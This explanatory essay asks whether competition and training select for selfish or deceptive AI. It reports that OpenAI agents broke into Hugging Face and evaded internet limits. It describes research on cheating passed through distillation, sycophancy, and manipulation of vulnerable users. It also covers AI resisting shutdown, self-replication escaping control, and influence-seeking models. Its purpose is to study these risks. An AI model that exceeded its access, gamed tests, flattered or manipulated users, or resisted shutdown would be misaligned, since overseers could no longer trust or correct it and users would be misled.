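Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes Amodei's promise that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, and he argued that more money only strengthened the company's resolve. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities.

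The prospectus also contains reasons for Anthropic to keep growing. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company's central plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down much unless the whole industry does. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. Nearly $70 billion of that is due within a year, slightly more than four times its revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

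Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, which brought in roughly $79 billion more. It could meet a year's commitments three times over without earning anything, but its total commitments are more than four times what it holds. It could afford a temporary pause, but to stop growing it would probably have to renegotiate or break its contracts. Its fixed payments are for growth, whereas Jensen wanted firms to take on debt because fixed payments stop managers from wasting money on growth.

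### How much did restraint cost?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their AI training in 2026. In July OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until late August. It paused more training in September after another agent got around limits on its internet access. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic said in August that it had suspended outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

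Altman also put off OpenAI's stock-market listing. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026) reports that Altman wanted to put safety first. Two months later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would be ready to list in 2027.

These decisions suggest that such companies have some choice despite competition. OpenAI gave up a product launch, which rivals could exploit, and both companies gave up training time. But a purely selfish company might have done the same. A model that breaks into other firms' computers can lead to lawsuits, lost customers and new laws, and OpenAI's first pauses came after its agents had broken into such computers. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell University professor cited by Head Topics, expects the real test to come when serving the public becomes costly.

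The cost of a pause in training depends on how long it lasts. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026. If that rate continued, and a pause delayed all the company's growth by the same length of time, a two-week pause would leave its revenue about 6% lower than otherwise, and a one-year pause 79% lower. These figures are illustrative, and no company grows that fast for long. Still, a company might accept a pause of a few weeks on its own but want everyone else to join a longer one, because the longer pause would cost it much more.

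Amodei has called for more time before AI reaches critical levels of capability. In a September essay quoted by Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it well. He was addressing the whole industry.

### Why two companies cannot establish a rule

OpenAI and Anthropic are well known because they grew. A laboratory that refused investors to protect its aims might have closed or stayed too small for anyone to study. Studying only the large survivors makes expanding as a means to other aims seem easier than it is, and may make compromise seem unavoidable even if small organisations rarely need it.

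The two cases aren't independent either. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and the companies compete for the same customers, staff and chips. Each can cite the other as a reason not to slow down. Even if the cases were independent, they could well match by coincidence. If half of all such companies lost their purpose, two chosen at random would both have lost it a quarter of the time.

Nobody can observe what either company would have done without its charitable owner or its trust. Their purposes are also broad enough to justify either releasing a model so that people benefit from it or withholding it so that nobody gets hurt. A better study would follow many organisations from their founding, including those that failed, and define in advance which decisions count as abandoning the purpose. Researchers studying nursing homes can count deaths, but there is no comparable measure of whether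 an AI company has served humanity.

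## Would automated systems pass on their values more faithfully?

A charity that grows has to hire people who don't fully share its aims, and in 2023 OpenAI's board couldn't keep a chief executive out once the staff revolted. An organisation whose staff were all copies of one computer program might avoid both problems. Anyone who plans far ahead would like her descendants to share her values. Human parents have little control over that, but a system that could write its successors' values directly would have a great deal. Christiano thought this was perhaps the most fundamental change machine intelligence would bring.

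In the Price equation, such control would bring the transmission term close to zero. It would also make selection more powerful, as Christiano recognised, because selection can act only on traits that last. In the earlier example, the altruists' growth factor is 0.1% lower than the egoists' in every generation. If one in 500 of the egoists' successors turned out to be altruists, and none changed the other way, the egoists' share would shrink, because the 0.2% lost to drift each generation would exceed their 0.1% advantage. With perfect copying, their share would keep growing. Faithful copying therefore protects altruism only if the neutrality claim is very nearly true.

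### Copies, backups and resets

Computers can keep information intact by comparing several copies of it. Suppose an AI system takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between one inspection and the next. A single copy would pick up about 8 million errors. If the owner keeps three copies and takes a majority vote on each bit, an error survives only where at least two copies fail in the same place, which leaves about 24 errors. With five copies, the chance of even one error surviving is less than one in ten thousand. Voting doesn't help if the copies fail together, for example because somebody with access to all five has altered them.

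In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives several reasons to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could hold values steady. He defines AGI as AI that can do almost all human labour more cheaply or more effectively than people can. A written charter leaves out some of what its founder meant, and later readers may disagree with the rest. An AGI system could carry a much fuller account of the founder's values and respond to threats to the computers that store it. It also need not age or die, so no younger generation would take over with different opinions. If its goals drifted anyway, its owners might be able to reset it to an earlier state.

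Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman developed this case in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), arguing that institutions run by AGI could probably pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. "Lock-in" means fixing values so firmly that nothing later changes them.

Resetting a system to an earlier copy works only if somebody notices that the system's values have drifted, objects to the change and still controls the backups. A system whose values have changed may judge the change to be an improvement. An older copy could inspect newer ones, but it would have to work out whether they had lost a value or learned something it hadn't.

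### Organisations made of copies

Identical copies can also develop different values once they start work, because they have different experiences. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a way to prevent this in emulations, which are software models of human brains accurate enough to do the same work. An owner would save an emulation with suitable loyalties, test copies of it in staged situations and examine their software directly. The owner could then run as many copies as needed. Each would work for a limited time and consent to deletion before its values had changed much, and a fresh copy of the saved version would replace it.

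Shulman calls groups whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims superorganisms, and he expects them to win in an unregulated market. A company could save an emulation when it was rested and alert, then use a copy of that state for every short task, so that its workers were never tired. Superorganisms might also take risks in war that individuals would refuse. If a surprise attack would destroy an enemy but kill 90% of the attacker's population, ordinary citizens would each face a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism could replace its losses with new copies. Shulman's talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, extended the argument from emulations to intelligent software in general.

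This self-sacrifice doesn't make a superorganism's values altruistic, since the shared aim could be the power of one ruler.

Companies might grow far larger if their workers all had the same aims. Wei Dai argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. Suppose each worker adds $100,000 a year to a company's output, and each pair of workers costs it $20 a year in meetings, misunderstandings and office politics. Once the company has 5,000 people, the next recruit would form 5,000 new pairs, which would cost as much as she adds, so the company stops hiring.

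Much of that cost comes from people wanting different things, so managers have to check on staff and departments hide information from each other. Copies of an AGI system that all served the chief executive's aims could ask each other for the truth. In the example, removing differences in aims would raise the company's best size to 50,000 if they caused nine tenths of the cost, or to 10,000 if they caused half.

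In the comments on Dai's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah wrote that when he worked in large companies, his aims hadn't conflicted with theirs. He had difficulty because the company's plan was too big and complicated for him to understand. He added that copies with identical values would still have to explain such a plan to each other. Dai answered that a huge company could run its divisions almost as separate firms, with a chief executive who stepped in only where coordination was worthwhile. Shah came to agree that conflicting aims are the bigger problem. Dai remained somewhat unsure, partly because Hanson had told him that people with perfectly matched values can still coordinate badly.

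In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, and copying whole teams that have worked well together. Copies would also send what they learned back to a central system. Patel gives only a 25% chance that such firms will work roughly this way.

His essay quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that the best companies haven't cloned themselves and taken over every market because they consist of people, whom nobody can copy. Yudkowsky gave much the same reason for thinking that corporations hardly evolve. Automated firms would remove this obstacle. If a ruthless firm did slightly better than a kind one, its owners could copy it exactly, and selection could keep adding to the advantage for as long as the copying continued.

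Copying doesn't remove the agency problem altogether. Patel expects it to disappear among the staff but get worse between the firm and its shareholders, because the AI managers would know almost everything about the business while the shareholders would know no more than they do now. The people a charity is meant to help would be in an even weaker position, since they don't own shares.

### Faithful copies of what?

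Exact copying would preserve whatever values a system started with. In the earlier example, hiring from the public raised average altruism from 0.10 to 0.19. If every organisation had instead expanded by copying itself at the same rate, the average would have stayed at 0.10. The copies Shulman describes could staff an entire police force and bureaucracy, with one official for every other resident. He notes that such a state could use them to enforce a liberal democratic constitution or to maintain a permanent totalitarian regime, whereas dictators today grow old and have to rely on people who may turn against them.

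Passing on values faithfully can also preserve mistakes. An altruist in 1700 who fixed her values permanently might have excluded people she would have wanted to help after more thought. She could instead have told her successors to help others and to keep asking what that requires. But they would have to preserve the instruction to keep asking, and it would give them a respectable reason to change her other values.

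Competition may also make it expensive to keep values fixed. Some changes to an emulation might make it more productive but carry a risk of insanity or altered values, and Shulman warns that competitors could force each other to adopt them. Suppose each change raises output by 5% and has a 2% chance of destroying a system's altruism. After 20 changes, its output is 2.65 times what it was, and there is a 67% chance that it is still altruistic. Multiplying the two gives 1.77, so an altruist who wants the greatest expected amount of help for others does better to accept all 20 changes than to refuse them, provided that a system which loses its altruism does no harm. If many altruists do the same, a third of them will lose their values even though they could have preserved them exactly. (All these figures are illustrative.)

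Assadi sees the same danger in systems that anyone can copy and modify. Under uncontrolled competition, digital minds might quickly become more committed to their work or more afraid of doing it badly, and lose whatever didn't help them compete. So the technology that would let people preserve values could also change those values faster than biological evolution did. The outcome depends partly on whether owners can turn down improvements and still compete.

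### Training a new model

AI companies can copy an existing model exactly. When they make a better one, they have to train it, and training doesn't reproduce values exactly.

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers first adjust the weights until the model predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of writing, which produces a base model. They then train it on examples of the answers they want, and reward it for answers that people, other models or automatic tests rate highly. Some companies also describe the character they want the model to have. Anthropic calls its description a constitution and uses it to train Claude.

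Developers can reuse the description, the examples and the ratings for the next model, but they can't yet find the weights that hold a model's values and move them into a new one. A model with a new base therefore has to learn the values from those materials, much as a recruit learns from her predecessor's handbook. If developers keep training the old model instead, more of it carries over, but the extra training can still change how it behaves.

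OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the same month that it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that developers can't rely on good conduct carrying over to a new version. But OpenAI may have been applying stricter standards by then, and one case doesn't show how often successors behave worse.

### Learning from lists of numbers

Models can also inherit traits that nobody meant to pass on. Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher, a process called distillation. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's preferences from data that seem to have nothing to do with them, and called this subliminal learning. Their experiment had four steps:

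1. Give the teacher an instruction such as "You love owls" and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. Throw out any answer that contains anything except numbers and punctuation.
3. Take the same base model that the teacher came from, without the instruction, and train it on the remaining lists.
4. Ask this student about its favourite animal.

The student often chose the teacher's favourite. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), such a student may also mention owls when answering everyday questions, even though a person or another model checking the training data would find little trace of owls in it.

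*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with several animals and 10,000 lists per dataset. One student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50.4% afterwards, but this was the best result from a range of settings. The researchers used LoRA, a kind of training that needs less computing power because it leaves the original weights alone and learns a limited set of adjustments to them. When they allowed very few adjustments, the student mentioned wolves only about 1% of the time, and when they retrained all the weights, the effect disappeared.

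How often the student mentioned wolves also depended on its instructions. Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, normally start with a sentence that states their name and maker. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that sentence and in 12.9% without it. Exact copies can therefore behave quite differently when they are given different instructions, as the teacher and student are in step 1. An organisation made of copies would have to protect their instructions as carefully as their weights.

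In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found the effect after retraining all of a model's weights, so they disagree that it needs LoRA. Their main model was about one-fortieth the size of the Qwen model that Nief and colleagues used, so neither result settles what happens in the largest systems. They also tested how much the teacher and the student need to have in common. The table shows how often a student came to favour the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did, and the typical rise, in percentage points, in the probability of naming that animal in those cases.

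| Teacher and student | Students that beat every comparison | Median rise in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

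Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different bases, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. The newer results suggest that transfer can occur without a shared base but is usually much weaker. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found substantially weaker transfer between different models than within the same one. If so, hidden traits should pass most easily between versions that share a base, and less easily when a company switches to a new base.

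*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that a tendency to cheat can also pass from teacher to student through lists of numbers. The researchers used a chess game that a model can win only by tampering with the game itself, for example by overwriting the position on the board. They altered the internal activity of a teacher model so that it tried to cheat every time, then trained students on 100,000 lists of numbers it had produced. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from an unaltered teacher, or from teachers altered at random, tried to cheat in at most 7.3%.

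This transmission is strong enough to matter but far from exact, as the students kept about 53% of the gap between the original model and the teacher. If every later generation also kept 53%, only about 4% of the gap would remain after five generations. Nobody has established that it would shrink like this, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) suggests investigating whether traits last through repeated distillation. A trait can also change during transmission. In experiments with preferences for 30 colours, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found strong transfer between similar preferences, and a student could take on a related preference more strongly than the one its teacher had.

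Developers may be able to block such transfer. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method for finding and preventing it that doesn't require knowing the trait in advance. The researchers tested the method on only one model, and the method assumes that the teacher shows the trait consistently across tasks. A teacher that cheats only when it detects no monitoring would break that assumption.

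None of these experiments measured concern for others, but they show that checking the content of training data isn't enough to control what a successor inherits. A developer might remove every selfish remark from a teacher model's output and still pass on some of its selfishness, or switch to a new base model and lose some of the teacher's kindness.

### When models help to make their successors

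Christiano imagined systems that would choose their successors' values. Today, AI companies choose their models' values, under pressure to produce models that customers will pay for, but the models do a growing share of the work of developing AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised that work. The estimate is self-reported and relies on ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

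Leading a quarter of the research doesn't give Claude a quarter of the influence over its successors' values. A project that makes training cheaper may have no effect on values, while a much smaller project to write or rate example answers could affect them a great deal. The 26% figure doesn't separate the two kinds of work.

Passing on values faithfully from one Claude model to the next would help preserve Anthropic's stated purpose only to the extent that the earlier model had acquired it. If training had instead taught that model to please whoever rates its answers, faithful transfer would pass that aim on to its successor, and Anthropic's staff would be less able to correct it because they would be doing less of the work themselves.

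## What is selected when people and markets choose among AI systems?

A model's traits reach its successors only if somebody wants more models like it. For now, AI companies decide which models to develop further, and their customers influence that choice by which models they pay for.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour selfish AI systems even if many developers try to build kind ones. Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, relies on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

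1. *Variation.* AI systems differ in their goals, knowledge and ability to plan.
2. *Retention.* New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, adjust or imitate them. Even a model trained from scratch often reuses its predecessors' data and design.
3. *Differential fitness.* Some systems spread more than others.

Hendrycks thinks AI will meet all three conditions for natural selection, which he says tends to produce selfish behaviour. He adds that AI generations could pass in minutes. At that speed, even a small disadvantage could add up within days.

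In one of his examples, a careful company tells its AI system never to break the law, while a rival tells its own not to get caught. The rival's system will generally do better because it has more options. In another, a system outlasts others because it is more awkward to switch off. In a third, a system spreads because it seems useful, even though it isn't. Developers try to reward true answers, but they can reward only what their raters believe to be true, so a model may learn to be a "yes man".

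Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. He often counts it as selfish when an AI system takes over a task and leaves somebody jobless. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the word to systems that help people build more intelligent AI that happens to be harder to understand, because this reduces human control.

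This definition concerns conduct, so we can infer little from it about a system's final aims. A medical system that cared only about patients might put thousands of doctors out of work, and it would spread further the better it treated people. It might also resist being switched off so that it could treat more patients. Hendrycks could be right that such conduct will spread, even if selfish values do not become more common. If the neutrality claim is correct, we should expect much the same thing, since far-sighted altruists and egoists would compete in the same way.

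### Dogs, crops and weeds

When Lewontin's three conditions are met, some traits will spread at the expense of others, but the conditions don't determine which ones. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that dog breeding meets all three. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many dogs have become meek and obedient, because people kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding.

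Their test of domestication is whether people control reproduction. House cats only partly pass, since most of them choose their own mates. Today's AI systems pass because people decide which ones to develop and release. For example, OpenAI developed GPT-5, which did not evolve through competition among slightly different copies that GPT-4 made of itself.

Boudry and Friederich also doubt that competition between companies must favour dangerous products. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures that contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy, although critics once expected competition to erode its safety. In both industries, regulators, courts and customers punished companies for dangerous mistakes.

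They accept that a domesticated system can still be dangerous. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army may want AI that is good at killing. Breeders can also get something they didn't want, as when a new variety of potato turns out to be poisonous.

When farmers repeatedly weeded rice fields by hand, they pulled out the barnyard grass they could recognise, and the grass that survived came to look more and more like rice. The farmers controlled which plants lived, but they could select only on appearance.

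Customers have a similar problem when they can't see the harm a product does. Passengers hear about plane crashes, but somebody who follows flattering advice may never learn that the advice was bad. So the comparison with aviation is most reassuring about failures that customers can see.

Boudry and Friederich argue that deception can't explain where an AI system's selfish aims come from, because a system that hides such aims from its breeders must already have them. This is a good reply to worries about scheming AI, but it doesn't apply to systems that tell people what they want to hear. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, training will strengthen whatever produces agreement, even in a model with no aims of its own.

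### When deception adds to usefulness

A model by Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, shows how human judgement could favour deception. AI systems design their successors, and people decide how much computing power each system's successors receive. If yₘ is the amount of program *m* in the population, fₘ the resources people allocate to its successors and Qₙₘ the chance that it designs program *n*, then

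yₙ(t + 1) = Σ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

People control f, which is fitness in this model, but they don't control Q. Average fitness can fall because a successful program may design poor successors. Long-run success depends on how well a program's whole line of descendants does. Harris proves that if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of leaving descendants just like itself, fitness approaches the highest value the systems can reach.

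Suppose two systems are equally useful and deserve a score of 8, but one gains 3 extra points by misleading its evaluators. If each system's successors inherit its traits perfectly and receive resources in proportion to their score, the deceptive line's share of resources grows from half to 58% after one generation and 96% after ten. Selection in this model favours both usefulness and deception, so customers could see AI systems become steadily more useful while the systems also became less honest.

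Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. That would remove the reward for charming a judge, but a system could still exploit gaps in the test. Hendrycks describes a program that learned to score points in a boat-racing game by circling the same three targets without finishing the race. It is also hard to think of an objective test for good divorce advice.

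The model omits communication between AI systems and doesn't let them adapt their designs to how people behave. It shows what follows if deception is advantageous, but not how often it is.

### What users rewarded in GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote, and the company began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the reward that limited flattery.

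Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because the model's test scores were good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company overruled users' preference for the flattering version only after the flattery had become embarrassing. The episode supports Boudry and Friederich's point that breeders can intervene, but it also suggests that milder flattery might have survived.

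On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some of whom said they had lost a friend, and the company restored the older model for paying customers within days. Hendrycks had predicted that a system could survive by making people reluctant to switch it off. GPT-4o was restored without any sign that it had tried to bring this about. People also liked its writing style or had built their work around it, so its flattery was not necessarily the reason they wanted it back.

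The reprieve lasted about six months. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates its appeal, because newer models were the default and most users didn't pay. Still, a small group's attachment had delayed the model's removal.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed ratings of the kind developers use in training and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

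In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. They also ran experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Flattering answers left participants more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

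These experiments measured people's intentions soon afterwards, so the lasting effects are unknown. Part of the harm would fall on the other person in the quarrel, who isn't the customer, so even a user who knew exactly what the model was doing might keep paying for it.

Average ratings can also conceal harm to a minority. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), by Marcus Williams and colleagues, describes models trained on feedback from simulated users. When only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving well towards everyone else. At that rate, a developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

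Other buyers reward different traits. A company that uses AI to find mistakes in its accounts loses money if the system approves everything, and a programmer soon notices when code doesn't run. In the simulated markets that Pilgrim and colleagues studied, accuracy rose or fell depending on what buyers paid for. Flattery should do best where people judge an answer by how it makes them feel, and worst where they can quickly check it.

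### Appearing to care

Training a system to sound warm can make it less helpful. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to sound warmer. Depending on the task, the warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. The warmer models were also more likely to accept a user's false beliefs, particularly when the user seemed sad. A buyer who chose the model that seemed to care most would have received less accurate information.

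Good advice can still win customers if enough of them discover that it was good. Suppose, for illustration, that flattery makes a user 5 percentage points more likely to stay with a service, while honest advice makes her 20 points more likely to stay, but only if she later recognises its value. Honest advice then keeps more customers than flattery if more than a quarter of users recognise its value. People are more likely to recognise good advice about a leaking roof than about a marriage, because they soon find out whether the roof still leaks.

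Even a market that rewarded only good advice would not necessarily favour altruistic values. A system that cared only about its own survival would have good reason to advise paying customers well, and a system that cared about its user might care about nobody else. If a landlord wants help evicting a tenant, a system more devoted to the landlord may leave the tenant worse off. An altruistic system would care about the tenant too, but the market would not reward it for that, because the tenant isn't paying for the service.

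Selecting AI systems for obedience would not make the systems themselves altruistic. How altruistically or selfishly they acted would depend on the people who own and use them, with each person's influence roughly proportional to how much AI they can afford.

### When breeding could give way to unguided selection

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they went feral, meaning that they reproduced without human supervision and competed to survive. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels drew a similar distinction in an April 2026 paper. According to The Living Library's summary, *Evolvable AI*, people choose which systems reproduce in "breeder" scenarios, while in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises in open environments and human control erodes. In ecosystem scenarios, selfish replication reliably leads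 to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

For the first kind of selection to give way to the second, AI systems would have to copy themselves without permission and obtain enough computing power to keep running. The copies would have to differ and pass those differences on to their own copies. People would also have to be unable or unwilling to shut them all down.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites one study in which AI systems replicated without explicit instructions and another in which they copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the computers they attacked. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model can reproduce with inherited variation. However, the researchers supplied what was needed to run, train and sample from the models, much as a host cell supplies the machinery a virus needs.

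The same study notes that a line of models that learns to copy itself perfectly stops evolving, though it could still crowd out other lines.

*A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes a project called Spore.fun, in which each AI agent has a tradable digital token and may produce two "children" once the token's total value reaches a set threshold. This falls somewhere between breeding and unguided selection, because traders influence which agents reproduce but need not want any particular trait to spread. Someone who buys a token because she expects its price to rise helps breed agents that attract speculators.

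Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the outcome depends on what selection rewards and who controls reproduction, and that the feral scenario is further away than the three researchers suggest. The researchers reply that even breeding can go wrong, because people can test only how a complex system behaves, which may not reveal rare but catastrophic failures, and because a deceptive system could gain influence over people and use it to start reproducing. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeding and feral evolution useful but think regulators need measurable thresholds to apply it.

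The evidence so far shows that AI systems have some of the necessary abilities, but not that a population of them could survive for long while people tried to remove it. Computer viruses already copy themselves without permission, but most don't evolve because their copies don't vary.

Selection could still be deliberate if people lost control of how AI systems reproduce. Boudry and Friederich think intelligent systems might plan their own evolution, as Christiano hoped far-sighted systems would. But the first systems to copy themselves without permission would all be willing to override people, because a system that respected its owners' decisions would not do so. If altruistic systems tended to respect such decisions, they would be underrepresented from the start, even if later selection favored no particular values.

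### Drift that nobody intends

People could also lose influence even if every AI system remained under somebody's control. Three accounts describe how a society might drift in a direction nobody chose, and they differ on what competition selects.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano discusses how models are selected during training. Developers search through vast numbers of possible behaviors and keep those that score well. A model that seeks influence would also score well, because doing what its trainers reward is a good way to gain influence. Developers therefore can't use the score to tell it apart from a model that simply aims to do its job.

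This applies the neutrality claim's reasoning to training. Christiano drew hope from that reasoning in 2013, when he thought altruists could keep up with egoists, but in 2019 it gave him a reason to worry that dangerous models could keep up with safe ones.

Christiano said he didn't know how often such models would appear. He feared they might be common because many goals give a system a reason to seek influence, while few goals match what its developers intend. The models' values would start to matter once people could no longer correct them, perhaps during a war or natural disaster in which many automated systems failed together.

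The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes selection among companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his story, firms adopt software that manages their staff, and the firms that automate most can make deals faster than the others. Automated firms in mining, construction, power and manufacturing increasingly trade with each other, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They replace their remaining workers, who receive generous retirement packages. People eventually realise that the firms are not serving their long-term interests, but by then people depend on the firms too much to stop them. The web then uses up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

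One company's values make little difference here, because another company takes its place if it refuses to automate, but the values of all the companies together would matter a great deal. The story also requires the owners to lose control at some point, since they too would die without oxygen. If their AI systems served them faithfully and truthfully, the owners would know about the danger in time, although they might still fail to agree on what to do.

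*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any hostile AI or sudden breakthrough. These institutions serve people partly because they need human workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government would have less reason to listen to voters if it raised most of its revenue from automated companies, and less to fear from them if its army were automated.

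Here competition selects practices, such as letting software decide who gets a loan. A practice can spread from one institution to another without any firm closing or model replacing its rivals. The software may do exactly what the bank wants, so obedient AI wouldn't prevent the drift. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts and notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving while institutions still needed people, much of the pressure would disappear.

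| Account | What competition selects | Would altruistic AI change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like* | Models that score well in training | Yes, but the score can't identify it |
| *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* | Companies that produce and trade fastest | Only if enough companies used it |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Practices that work without people | Only if institutions let it put people's influence ahead of efficiency |

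In the last two accounts, people can contribute to the drift while wishing it would stop. Suppose a bank requires staff to approve every loan, which takes three days, while its competitor uses software that processes applications in seconds. Most borrowers will go to the competitor, including some who would rather live in a country where people made these decisions. A borrower who chose the slower bank on principle would wait three days for her money, and software would still decide nearly everyone else's loans.

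## Could coordination stop competition from deciding which values last?

A borrower who wants people rather than software to decide who gets a loan can't make that happen by choosing a slower bank where people decide. But if a law required every bank to have people make these decisions, no bank would lose customers by doing so. Coordination on a larger scale might stop competition from deciding which values last.

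Assadi uses *evolutionary future* for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction, good or bad, that almost nobody would have chosen. Competition that people set up deliberately, such as a market they want for its products, doesn't count, and neither does a compromise that leaves everyone partly dissatisfied.

His main example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than foragers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than foragers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

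A small difference in growth would have been enough for farmers to outnumber foragers. If farmers began as 1% of the population and their number grew by 0.1% a year while the number of foragers stayed the same (illustrative figures), farmers would make up 60% of the population after 5,000 years.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi admits that nobody left memoirs about becoming a farmer, and he offers his account only as plausible. The account also concerns a way of life, not final aims. Early farmers may have cared about others as much as foragers did, so the example is evidence that competition can spread things people would have rejected, but not that it makes people selfish.

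Assadi judges an outcome by whether people would have chosen it beforehand. Digital minds that had evolved to love work might be glad of the change, but their approval wouldn't count as a choice because it would come afterward.

In most countries the economy has grown faster than the population, which leaves people with wealth to spend on things that don't help them compete. This can make competition seem too weak today to decide which values last. Assadi thinks the surplus may not last, because it will shrink if technology approaches its limits while the population keeps growing. With a fixed total income and 1% more people every year, income per person halves about every 70 years, and digital minds could multiply much faster than 1% a year. Slower technological change would also give the most competitive practices time to spread before they go out of date. Assadi acknowledges that it is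 disputed whether population growth will continue.

He considers three things that might prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong agreements among many powers, and a strong advantage for defence.

### A world government

A world government could ban practices that help groups compete but that people don't want. It could also change how fast groups grow. In the earlier example, a charity's influence grew by a factor of 1.1 and a firm's by 1.2. If the two start out equal, moving about 4% of the firm's resources to the charity in every period would cancel the firm's advantage and make the selection term zero.

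To do this, the government would have to know which organisations were altruistic, but it could observe only their conduct. If it gave money to charities, selfish founders would have a reason to set up charities, much as the selfish founder in Glaeser and Shleifer's model chooses to run a non-profit.

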